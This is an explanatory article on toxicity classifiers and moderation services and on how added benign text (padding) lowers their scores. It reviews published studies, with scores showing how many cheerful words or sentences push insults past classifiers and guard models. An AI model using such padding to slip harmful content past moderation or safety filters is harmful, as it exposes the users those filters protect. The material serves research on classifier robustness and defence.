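# How toxicity classifiers and moderation services respond to added benign text and to different languages

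## What does a moderation service measure, and who relies on it?

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the likelihood that readers would judge the text toxic. Several companies run such classifiers as moderation services. A website or app sends a comment to the service and receives scores almost at once. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered for free since 2017. Researchers have found two weaknesses in these services. Padding, meaning harmless words or sentences placed before or after a harmful message, can lower the message's score. The score can also depend on the message's language, and sometimes the service returns no score because it cannot identify the language. How much harm either weakness does depends on how sites use the scores.

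### One comment's path

Suppose a reader comments "You are an idiot" on a news story, and the site's software sends the comment to Perspective. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes a simple exchange in which the site submits a string of text and receives a score for each "attribute" it requested. Toxicity is the main attribute, and the others include insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, gives 0.8 as a toxicity score this comment might receive.

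The service supplies only the score. The site chooses a threshold, the score above which it treats a comment as toxic, and decides what happens on either side of it. Comments below the threshold are usually published without anyone checking them. Above it, the software may ask the author to reword the comment, hold it until a moderator publishes or rejects it, or remove it. ModsysML's *Google*, a repost of Jigsaw's developer documentation, gives the example of a platform with few moderators that publishes everything under 0.9 and holds the rest. That platform would publish "You are an idiot" immediately. Research papers generally use lower thresholds, between 0.5 and 0.7 according to *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023), and at those thresholds the platform would hold the comment for a moderator.

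The makers of these services advise keeping people involved in moderation. Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, warned early on that "the models make too many errors" for automated moderation. In *Moderation*, the guide to its free service, OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals and not as automatic blocking decisions. But if a site holds only high-scoring comments for review, its moderators can catch only the harmless comments that scored too high. A harmful comment with a low score is published, and no moderator sees it unless a reader complains.

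Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective takes a short text with no information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before, so a joke between friends gets the same score as an attack on a stranger if the words are the same. It also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation does not mention.

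### What counts as toxic

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Jigsaw had three to ten paid raters tag each training comment and labeled it with the share who called it toxic, so a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic was labeled 0.6. The classifier learns to predict that share for unrated comments.

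The score therefore predicts people's opinions, which vary. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and driving people away, while its instructions to raters require only one of the two.

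Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion, whereas toxicity covers rudeness of any sort. Calling a stranger an idiot is toxic but not hate speech. Hate speech can also contain no rude words, as in a calmly worded argument that members of some faith should lose the vote. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses this implicit kind. Many studies have still used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, often without mentioning the difference.

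OpenAI and Microsoft start from lists of content they want to control. OpenAI's service has thirteen categories, which cover harassment, hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and "illicit" advice, several with subcategories for more serious forms. Its guide gives "how to shoplift" as an example of an illicit phrase, though hardly anyone would leave a discussion because of it. Abuse of chess players counts as harassment, not hate, because chess players are not a protected group. Microsoft uses four categories (hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm). Amazon's toxicity detector has seven, according to *ToxicContent*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. One text can therefore score high on one service and low on another even if both apply their own definitions correctly.

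### Classifiers, guard models and general language models

Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety are all classifiers trained specifically for moderation. The same is true of the toxicity detector in Amazon Comprehend, a broader text-analysis service. In each case, the vendor sets the standard categories. Perspective covers 18 languages, while Amazon's detector currently supports only English and caps each text at one kilobyte, according to AWS's *DetectToxicContent*.

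A guard model is a language model further trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It usually runs alongside a chatbot, checks both the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply against a safety policy, and blocks or flags anything that violates the policy (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *EXPGUARD*). Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard are well-known families. With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the operator supplies the policy as written instructions and can change the definition of harm by editing them.

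Some operators use a general language model, of the kind that powers chatbots, instead of a specialised one. They give it the site's rules and a comment, and ask for a verdict. This gives them the most freedom over what to look for, but the verdict also depends on how the instructions are worded. Hartmann and colleagues complain that people track versions of those instructions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its model.

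### What the number means

On most services, a toxicity score measures how likely a text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is, so a text scored 0.9 isn't necessarily worse than one scored 0.6. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the guide to a separate Google service, gives the example of "The robot punched me", which may get a higher score for violence than "The robot slashed me up" although the second describes the worse injury. OpenAI also defines its scores as the model's confidence that a text belongs in a category. Microsoft's scale is meant to measure severity, with four grades from safe to high. For Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models, AWS's *Score definitions* uses the term "severity score", but the term refers to a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely a text matches a definition.

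The score is also not a dependable probability. According to Jigsaw's documentation, 0.8 means that eight people in ten would find the comment toxic, which fits how Jigsaw made its labels. But Hartmann and colleagues deny that the score tracks agreement among raters or anything else that can be checked, and Nogara and colleagues also say it has no absolute meaning. One reason is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike the mix on any real forum.

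Suppose that four out of five comments with a score of 0.8 in the half-and-half collection are toxic. Toxic comments then get that score four times as often as harmless ones do. In a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, there are 90 harmless comments for every 10 toxic ones, so the ratio of toxic to harmless comments with a score of 0.8 is 4 × 10 to 1 × 90, and only about 31% are toxic. If one comment in a hundred is toxic, the figure drops to about 4%. It is safer to use the score to rank comments, and to test any threshold on comments from the site where it will be used.

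### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless text that it labels harmful, and a false negative is a harmful text that it labels safe. Three measures summarise how often this happens:

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are.

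This invented example has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful. Both columns use the same classifier and scores but different thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Harmful comments missed (false negatives) | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless comments flagged (false positives) | 40 | 10 |
| Precision | 80 ÷ 120 = 67% | 60 ÷ 70 = 86% |
| Recall | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
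| F1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

F1 hardly changes between the two settings, but at 0.7 moderators review 70 comments instead of 120. Thirty fewer innocent users have their comments held up, but twice as many harmful comments get through. The better setting depends on which error the site's operators are more worried about, which can't be determined from F1.

Studies of attacks on classifiers often report an evasion rate, the share of harmful test texts that a system labels safe. In the table, the rate for unaltered texts is already 20% at the lower threshold and 40% at the higher one. An evasion rate therefore means little without the threshold and the rate for the same texts before they were altered. A small change in score can also be enough for a manipulation to succeed. If the threshold is 0.7, a message that scores 0.75 will be labeled safe once its score falls by a little over 0.05.

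Some developers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives this figure for each category of its moderation model on text. Even within this one test, the model's performance varies by category, from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment.

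### Who relies on the scores

News publishers were among the first customers. According to Jigsaw's *Case Studies*, The New York Times had enough moderators to open comments on only about 10% of its articles, and it tripled the number of articles with comments after adopting Perspective. Nogara and colleagues also list Reddit, the Spanish newspaper El País and the gaming platform Faceit as users. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

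Researchers also came to depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. They set aside 18 critiques of the tool and sorted the other 223 by purpose. In 83, researchers evaluated Perspective or used it as a baseline. Another 50 used it to measure how people talk online, for instance in studies of political incivility. In 61, researchers used it to score the output of language models or to help probe them for harmful behaviour, and in 29 they used it to filter training data by removing text it scored as toxic.

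Jigsaw's documentation recommends a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering training data, because lower values increase the risk of bias. But OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a ready-made filtering tool, by default keeps only text with a score of 0.5 or less. Perspective also tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and of posts by and about LGBTQ+ people, so a strict filter removes a larger share of this text than of other text. If the developer also uses Perspective to evaluate the finished model, they cannot detect this loss from the results, because the same errors affect both the training data and the test.

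### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service is closing because AI capabilities have evolved and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool". Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct migration support.

Perspective's users have several alternatives. OpenAI's endpoint is free and handles both images and text. However, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns customers that they may have to recalibrate any policy that relies on the scores. Detoxify, the most widely used open-source classifier, runs on the user's own machines, so no provider can shut it off in the same way. But it covers only seven languages and was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Guard models are another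 option. The staff of Discourse, a company that makes forum software, advise customers to move to general language models through its own AI plugin. Commercial vendors such as Moderation API are also trying to attract Perspective's users.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both results tied to a fixed version and a clear account of what it measures. Their position paper is about documentation and control, and they did not test the alternatives' accuracy, so one of them may still work well for a site that only wants fewer insults under its articles. Researchers lose more, because nobody will be able to rerun older Perspective results after December. Those results were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which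 will let people compare a successor with it on those texts. The archive cannot provide scores for new texts, including padded messages.

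## How far does added benign text lower a toxicity score?

The effect varies widely between classifiers. When researchers added nine cheerful words to a three-word insult, some open models' scores fell from around 0.9 to below 0.1, while others hardly changed. Perspective's score fell by about 0.05 as the number of added words rose from one to sixteen.

The size of the measured effect also depends on the method. Some researchers track the score of one short phrase as they add benign words to it. Others add benign text to every harmful text in a test collection and count how many the classifier still flags. The first method tends to show a larger effect, partly because a few added words are enough to outnumber those in a three-word insult.

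### Random words after hate speech

Spammers have long tried to get past filters by adding words that the filters associate with legitimate mail, and researchers were writing about these "good word attacks" by 2005. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested padding on hate speech detectors. They rebuilt seven detectors from earlier research and added between 10 and 50 random words to the end of each hateful text in each detector's test set, leaving the original text unchanged.

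One source of the words was a list of the thousand most common words in a large collection of English books, without function words such as "the". The other was the harmless part of each detector's own training data, which an attacker would have to know or guess. The table shows F1 for the hate class. CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that read a text as a sequence of words.

| Detector | Training data | No padding | Common words | Words from harmless training texts |
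|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Simple neural network on characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| CNN+GRU | Tweets, hateful or not | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU | Tweets labeled for racism and sexism | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM | Tweets labeled for racism and sexism | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
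| Logistic regression on words | Tweets in three classes | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Only the hateful texts were padded, so each detector's false positives stayed the same, and its F1 fell only because it missed more of the hateful texts. Suppose a detector catches 75 of 100 hateful texts and wrongly flags 25 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.75. Its F1 would fall to 0.48 if it caught only about 40 of the hateful texts.

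Training data made a large difference. At worst, the CNN+GRU network lost about a third of its F1 when trained on the racism and sexism tweets, and four-fifths when trained on the tweets about refugees and Muslims. Network design also mattered, since the LSTM did much worse than the CNN+GRU when trained on the same racism and sexism tweets. The choice of padding words had less effect. Words from the training data lowered every detector's F1 more than other padding words did, but for the two character-based detectors the difference was only one or two hundredths.

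The results for the detector in the last row barely changed, which Gröndahl and colleagues attribute to its unusual training data. The tweets were divided into hateful, offensive but not hateful, and ordinary, and the offensive class made up 76% of them. A padded tweet would most easily escape the hateful label by looking offensive instead, but common English words don't look offensive. A site that sorted comments only into hateful and harmless couldn't rely on the same protection.

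The padding was also long relative to the texts it followed. Tweets in these collections average about 20 words, so adding 30 words, the middle of the range, more than doubles their length. The median Wikipedia comment is longer, at 42 words, but the two Wikipedia detectors lost about as much F1 as the most robust of the two-class Twitter detectors. The share of padding in a text therefore doesn't predict the drop in F1 by itself.

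Gröndahl and colleagues also tested Perspective, but in a different way. They took nine insulting sentences that it scored between 0.88 and 0.99, removed the spaces between the words, and added "love". All nine scores fell below 0.40, the upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic", and eight fell to between 0.35 and 0.37, whatever the original sentence. "Love" was probably the only word Perspective could still recognise, so the test mostly measured the effect of the missing spaces. The paper reports no result for Perspective with added benign text alone. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) does not isolate the effect of benign text either, because it combines that text with changes to the appearance of the harmful words.

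### Would readers still find the padded text toxic?

A lower score is a mistake only if the message is still as toxic with the benign text added. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that it generally is, because hateful material makes a text hate speech even when the rest of it is ordinary. They ran no tests with human readers.

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, had ten people rate the toxicity of 200 Wikipedia comments, with each person seeing either the original or an altered version of a comment. The alterations included padding and misspelled toxic words. Readers rated the original as more toxic only 14% of the time, and the ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Half of the original comments were harmless, so this is a fairly rough check, but it supports the view that readers still found the altered toxic comments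 toxic.

The same paper found a much smaller effect from padding, which repeated harmless fragments of the comment at its end. The test used BERT, a general-purpose language model that Google released in 2018 and that many developers have since trained further to classify toxicity. Padding raised the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that BERT missed from 8.6% to 11.8%. On a smaller collection of tweets, the share missed rose from 27.9% to 35.0%.

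Misspelling the toxic words raised BERT's evasion rate much more than padding did, to 39% on the Wikipedia comments and 69% on the tweets. Kurita and colleagues explain that misspelling removes the evidence of toxicity, whereas padding only dilutes it. They also tested their own classifier, which handles misspellings better. Padding raised this classifier's evasion rate more than BERT's on the Wikipedia comments, from 10.6% to 19.0%, but less on the tweets.

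BERT therefore looks more robust than most of the 2018 detectors, but the two papers also used different padding. Repeating fragments of an insulting comment may lower a score less than adding 10 to 50 new words, and neither paper tested both kinds of padding on the same classifier.

### One insult and nine cheerful words

In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) added up to nine positive words to the phrase "I hate you" and recorded the score at each length. They chose words with positivity ratings of at least 0.85 out of 1 in SentiWordNet, a database that rates words for positive and negative feeling. Their idea is that a message can have one part for the human reader and another for the classifier, and that the reader will skip the second part.

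If a classifier scored the bare phrase below 0.5, the researchers switched to a slightly ruder version. If the score was still above 0.5 after nine words, they kept adding words until the score fell below 0.5 or the text reached the classifier's maximum input length.

The test covered open English classifiers built on BERT and similar models, including RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT's score fell from 0.951 to 0.303 after nine benign words were added. ELECTRA's fell from 0.898 to 0.064 after three words and was 0.072 after nine. The table gives rounded scores for seven of the classifiers by number of added words.

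| Classifier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ELECTRA | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Facebook RoBERTa | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Skolkovo RoBERTa | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
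| English-abusive-MuRIL (apparently the ruder phrase) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Two classifiers still rated the message toxic well past nine added words. Skolkovo RoBERTa's score fell below 0.5 only after 23. English-abusive-MuRIL still rated the message toxic with high confidence after 252, when the text reached its maximum length and the insult made up less than 2% of the words.

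Berezin and colleagues say nine added words were enough to change the verdict of "almost every model", which somewhat overstates their results. They count 14 networks, but their full table has only 12 different names. Two appear twice, presumably because those models needed a ruder phrase to give a toxic verdict. One of the 12 scored the insult at only 0.32 before any words were added and has no second entry, so it had no correct verdict for the added words to change. Of the other 11, eight scored below 0.5 after nine words were added and three scored above it.

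The scores don't fall steadily as benign words are added. Facebook RoBERTa gave 1.00 with up to seven words, 0.03 with eight and 0.59 with nine, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would miss the message with eight words but flag it again with nine. ToxiGen HateBERT's toxicity score rose after the first word. The paper gives one score for each number of words, with no average over different words or orders, so we can't tell how much of any drop comes from the amount of padding and how much from the particular word added.

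Putting the benign words before the insult lowered the toxicity score slightly less than putting them after it. Adding a short label to tell readers that the extra words were meant for a machine made little difference to the scores.

### When the padding is a whole sentence

A string of unconnected cheerful words is easy to spot, so Berezin and colleagues also tried complete sentences. They used only very positive sentences of at least 100 characters from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences rated for positive or negative feeling.

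Adding one benign sentence misled every classifier that had flagged the bare insult. The toxicity score from a version of RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech, fell from 0.962 to 0.001. ELECTRA's score fell to 0.232. Skolkovo RoBERTa's score fell from 0.999 to 0.002, although it had taken 23 separate words to mislead that classifier.

The test can't establish that sentences are as effective as that last comparison suggests. At ordinary English word lengths, 100 characters is about 17 words, so one sentence may contain nearly as much text as the 23 words did, yet it lowered the score much more. The study didn't compare a sentence with the same words in scrambled order, which would separate the effect of grammar from the effect of length.

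English-abusive-MuRIL, the most resistant classifier in the word test, wasn't properly tested with sentences. The table lists it with the milder phrase, which it scored at only 0.126 before any padding, so the score had little room to fall. With a harsher phrase, its score might have stayed high or dropped sharply, as Skolkovo RoBERTa's did.

### Seven other languages

For languages other than English, native speakers translated the insult and some of the positive words. The results below come from the appendix of Berezin and colleagues' paper.

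| Language | Classifier | No padding | 1 word | 9 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | PhoBERT | 0.996 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| French | Detoxify | 0.749 | 0.834 | 0.511 |
| German | BERT-GermEval | 0.819 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Spanish | DeHateBERT | 0.970 | 0.962 | 0.045 |
| Spanish | Detoxify | 0.943 | 0.645 | 0.244 |
| Portuguese | DeHateBERT | 0.591 | 0.614 | 0.447 |
| Portuguese | Detoxify | 0.983 | 0.887 | 0.354 |
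| Turkish | Detoxify | 0.977 | 0.812 | 0.622 |
| Russian | Skolkovo | 0.814 | 0.186 | 0.005 |
| Russian | RuBERT | 0.689 | 0.360 | 0.052 |
| Russian | Detoxify | 0.973 | 0.863 | 0.414 |

Every score fell, and nine of the eleven ended below 0.5. The French score dropped to 0.415 after seven added words, then rose to 0.511. The Vietnamese score fell from nearly 1 to almost zero after a single added word. One word can hardly dilute a message that much, so the drop may be specific to that classifier or that word.

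Two columns in the shorter table in the paper's main text are almost certainly mislabeled. The table shows French falling to 0.045 and Turkish to 0.005, but the figures in those columns are identical to the appendix's results for Spanish DeHateBERT and Russian Skolkovo. Another table in the paper supports the appendix labels, since it gives the same unpadded score, 0.814, for the Russian classifier.

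The mistake affects one of the paper's main claims, that the attack works on seven languages from three language families. Turkish is the only Turkic language tested, and the score from its one classifier never fell below 0.5 with up to nine added words. Padding did lower the score enough that a site with a threshold of 0.7 would have let the message through after seven words, but the effect was much weaker than the main text suggests. Vietnamese is the only Austroasiatic language tested, and the evidence for it is one phrase on one classifier.

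### From one phrase to a collection of comments

A three-word insult is easy to dilute. Adding nine words makes it a quarter of the message, and adding a 100-character sentence makes it less than a tenth. Even without added text, the classifiers scored "I hate you" anywhere from 0.07 to 1.00. A long, specific threat might give a classifier much more evidence of toxicity, but Berezin and colleagues didn't include one in their word-by-word tests.

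One test, run as part of work on adversarial training, covered a whole dataset. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained on Jigsaw's collection of toxic Wikipedia comments and reached an F1 of 0.80 on the toxic class. Adding 50 positive words to the comments lowered F1 to 0.79, while adding 15 sentences lowered it to 0.44.

The first of these results is hard to reconcile with the tests on single phrases, where an open DistilBERT classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.45 after one added word and to 0.08 after nine. The two classifiers may have been trained differently, but the length of the original text probably matters too. A 42-word comment, the median length in the similar Wikipedia collection that Gröndahl and colleagues used, still makes up almost half of the text after 50 words are added. Adding fifteen sentences of at least 100 characters, or about 250 words, would reduce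 its share to around a seventh.

These figures suggest, but don't prove, that DistilBERT starts to miss a toxic comment only when the padding is much longer than the comment. The heavier padding also consisted of sentences instead of loose words, which may explain some of the difference. The paper doesn't make clear whether the harmless comments were also padded when F1 fell to 0.44. If they were, a change in false positives could account for some of the fall, so the score doesn't translate directly into an evasion rate.

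Later researchers have designed cleaner tests. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), language models had to pick out the harmful sentences in a text. The researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added only harmless ones. As they added more, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they picked were harmless. This is good evidence of dilution, though picking out sentences is a different task from giving a whole comment one score.

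Adding harmless text also makes the input longer, and length alone could cause errors. *LongGuard* (2026) separates the effects of dilution and length with two tests for guard models. One surrounds a short harmful passage with neutral text, and the other repeats the harmful passage to fill the same length. If a guard model fails only the first test, dilution is the cause; if it fails both, length is at least part of the cause. Berezin and colleagues did not include a control of this kind.

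They also didn't test neutral padding, so their study can't show that positive wording matters. They present positive words as an improvement on the random harmless words of earlier work, but they never compared the two directly. Nine neutral words might have worked just as well. In the closest comparison, from 2018, words from harmless training texts did only slightly more damage to most detectors than common English words did.

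Finally, they didn't ask readers whether the padded messages were still insulting. Most people would probably still find "I hate you" insulting when a row of cheerful words follows it, but some might take it as a joke. A toxicity score is supposed to predict readers' opinions, so a small drop could be correct, but a drop from 0.962 to 0.001 is much harder to defend.

### Perspective and OpenAI

Berezin and colleagues also tried padding on Perspective and on two versions of OpenAI's moderation model. OpenAI upgraded the version called "latest" automatically, and promised customers advance notice before it changed the one called "stable". These are some of the published scores:

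| Added words | Perspective | OpenAI latest | OpenAI stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.946 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.421 |
| 11 | 0.852 | 0.705 | 0.381 |
| 14 | 0.853 | 0.665 | 0.426 |
| 15 | 0.853 | 0.681 | 0.362 |
| 16 | 0.853 | 0.716 | 0.265 |

The paper's conclusion that the services are "also vulnerable" holds for only one of the three models at the paper's own threshold of 0.5. The score from OpenAI's stable model fell from 0.643 to 0.265, dropping below the threshold somewhere between the second and tenth added words. The other two models would have flagged the message at every length in the table.

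It is hard to justify calling Perspective "vulnerable". Its score fell by 0.046 between one word and sixteen, with the whole drop occurring by the tenth word. The extra words would change the outcome only on a site with a threshold between about 0.85 and 0.90. Perspective's limit of 501 characters per text doesn't explain the result, because sixteen ordinary words fit well within it. A separate weakness is that Perspective returned an error instead of a score when the padding was in another language.

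An older result also suggests that Perspective gave a lot of weight to individual rude words. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues found that it scored "You are great" at 0.03, and at 0.82 with a swear word added in the middle. If one bad word raises a classifier's score that much, good words that follow might well lower it only slowly. This may not explain the 2023 scores, though, because the model may have changed since 2018 and "I hate you" contains no swear word.

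OpenAI's latest model is a borderline case. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged the message with eleven added words, let it through with fourteen or fifteen, and flagged it again with sixteen. Someone could get past such a threshold by adding words, but adding more would not always help.

The table has no score for the message without padding, so it doesn't show the full effect. A separate table, for padding in other languages, gives the OpenAI models' scores for an unpadded English message, 0.872 for latest and 0.888 for stable. The paper doesn't confirm that this is the same message. If it is, the first positive word raised latest's score to 0.946 and lowered stable's to 0.643. After ten words, latest was only 0.025 below its unpadded score, while stable had lost more than half of its score. The paper gives no unpadded score for Perspective.

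The paper also omits the scores for two to nine added words, although it gives all of them for the open classifiers. It does not identify which of OpenAI's harm categories its figures refer to. Because the paper reports only one score at each length for one short message, the difference between latest and stable could reflect a real difference in robustness or just how each model happened to react to those words.

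No one can repeat the OpenAI test, because OpenAI shut down both models on 27 October 2025, according to its list of retired products, *Deprecations*. Until Perspective closes, researchers with access could rerun the Perspective part in a few minutes and fill in the missing rows for the current model. That wouldn't show whether the 2023 figures were right, because Jigsaw may have retrained the model since.

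## Why does harmless text change the score of harmful text?

Padding affects some classifiers far more than others, so no single cause is likely to explain every case. At least four mechanisms could be at work:

- Dilution: the classifier gives the whole text one score, and the harmful words make up a smaller part of a longer text.
- Counter-evidence: the classifier has learned that certain words are typical of harmless comments, and those words push the score down.
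- Position: words at the start or end of a text count for more than words elsewhere.
- Truncation: the classifier reads only part of the text, and padding can push the harmful words out of that part.

Several of these causes can act at once, and you can't tell from a falling score which one is responsible. The evidence is strongest for truncation, at least in Perspective, and weakest for position.

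### What whole-comment labels teach

Jigsaw's raters judged each training comment as a whole, so their labels didn't identify which words they objected to. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels, and it can learn to lower a comment's score for any word that tends to appear in harmless comments.

Suppose "wonderful" appears in 1 of every 100 toxic comments and 4 of every 100 harmless ones. Its presence then cuts the odds that a comment is toxic to a quarter of what they would otherwise be, and a classifier trained on those comments will probably treat the word as a sign of harmlessness. This is useful for ordinary comments, because people who write "wonderful" are usually being pleasant. This misleads the classifier when someone adds the word only to influence the score, because the word then has no connection with the rest of the message.

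Perspective has made the opposite mistake, scoring harmless comments too high, for a similar reason. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, and the model then gave high scores to harmless comments with the same terms. Jigsaw had already audited the labels for accuracy, so careless rating wasn't the obvious explanation. A cheerful word can presumably lower a score in the same way, because it usually appears in harmless comments.

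Berezin and colleagues also attribute the success of padding to labels given to whole messages, but they didn't test this explanation. To test it, one could train the same network twice, once with labels for whole comments and once with labels for individual phrases, and compare how far padding lowers each version's scores.

The better evidence comes from studies that varied the padding. In Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, words from harmless training texts hurt detection more than common English words did. Both kinds of padding made the texts longer, so the difference must come from the choice of words, which points to the counter-evidence explanation. However, the difference was small for most detectors. The 2025 test in which language models had to find harmful sentences among harmless ones supports the dilution explanation.

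### A toy calculation

This example uses a toy classifier with invented numbers. Each word has a contribution, positive for hostile words and negative for words typical of harmless comments. The classifier averages the contributions to get a number x, then turns x into a toxicity score with the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). The score is 0.5 when x is 0, higher when x is positive and lower when x is negative.

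For example, a message of four hostile words that contribute +2 each has an average of 2 and a score of 0.88. Adding n benign words that contribute −1 each changes the average to (8 − n) ÷ (4 + n). With eight added words, the contributions cancel out and the score is 0.5. With nine, the score is 0.48, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 publishes the message even though it still contains all four hostile words.

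These benign words both lengthen the text and subtract from the total. If they contributed 0 instead, they would only lengthen the text. The average would then be 8 ÷ (4 + n), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so the score would approach 0.5 but stay above it. Adding neutral words therefore can't bring this message below a threshold of 0.5, although six of them would bring it below a threshold of 0.7.

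Neutral words can take the score below 0.5 if the classifier gives a low score to text with no evidence either way. This default is reasonable because most comments are harmless. Subtracting 1 from every average adds it to the toy model. The bare message now scores 0.73, four neutral words bring it down to 0.50, and a fifth takes it lower.

| Words added | Benign words contribute −1 | Benign words contribute 0 | Benign words contribute 0, classifier leans towards safe |
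|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Dilution occurs because the toy classifier averages the contributions of its words. If it added them up instead, neutral words would have no effect, while sixteen benign words at −1 would take the score from almost 1 to 0.0003. If it used only the highest contribution of any single word, the maximum would stay at +2 and the score at 0.88, however much neutral or benign padding was added. But a long, friendly comment that quoted one hostile word would also score 0.88. Scoring a text in segments and keeping the highest result, one of the defences discussed later, is a less extreme version of this method.

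The toy model also can't produce the largest measured drops. Its average never falls below −1, so its score in the first column never falls below 0.27, even with thousands of benign words. Adding a single sentence lowered one real classifier's score from 0.962 to 0.001, so something stronger than averaging mild evidence must have caused that drop.

### How transformers differ from the toy

Most current toxicity classifiers are transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT. In a transformer, a word's contribution to the score depends on the rest of the text. Each layer contains a step called attention, which updates the representation of every word by mixing in information from the other words. This mixture is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. The network calculates the weights from the text, so one word can get much more weight than its neighbours.

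If each hostile word in the toy example gets ten times the weight of a benign word, the average becomes (80 − n) ÷ (40 + n). Nine benign words now lower the score only to 0.81, and it takes 80 to bring it to 0.5. Attention that weights words this way might explain how English-abusive-MuRIL still flagged an insult after 252 added words, but Berezin and colleagues didn't examine the network to check. ELECTRA is also a transformer, yet its score collapsed after three added words, so whether a classifier with attention resists dilution depends on its training.

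Attention can also make padding more effective, because it lets the added words alter the representation of the hostile ones. The word "hate" starts with the same representation in "I hate you" and "I hate that you're leaving", but the two become increasingly different as they pass through the layers. In the toy example the hostile words always contribute +2, but in a transformer, padding may reduce their contribution as well as adding its own. These effects pass through many layers and needn't be gradual, which may be why Facebook RoBERTa's score didn't change until the eighth added word and then fell sharply.

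The network has to reduce the whole text to one result at the end. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer Perspective model in which the software puts a marker in front of every text and the network calculates the score from the representation at the marker's position. Evidence from both the insult and the padding has to reach that position. The model reads text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, and this helped it recognise insults with disguised spellings. None of the paper's robustness tests used padding.

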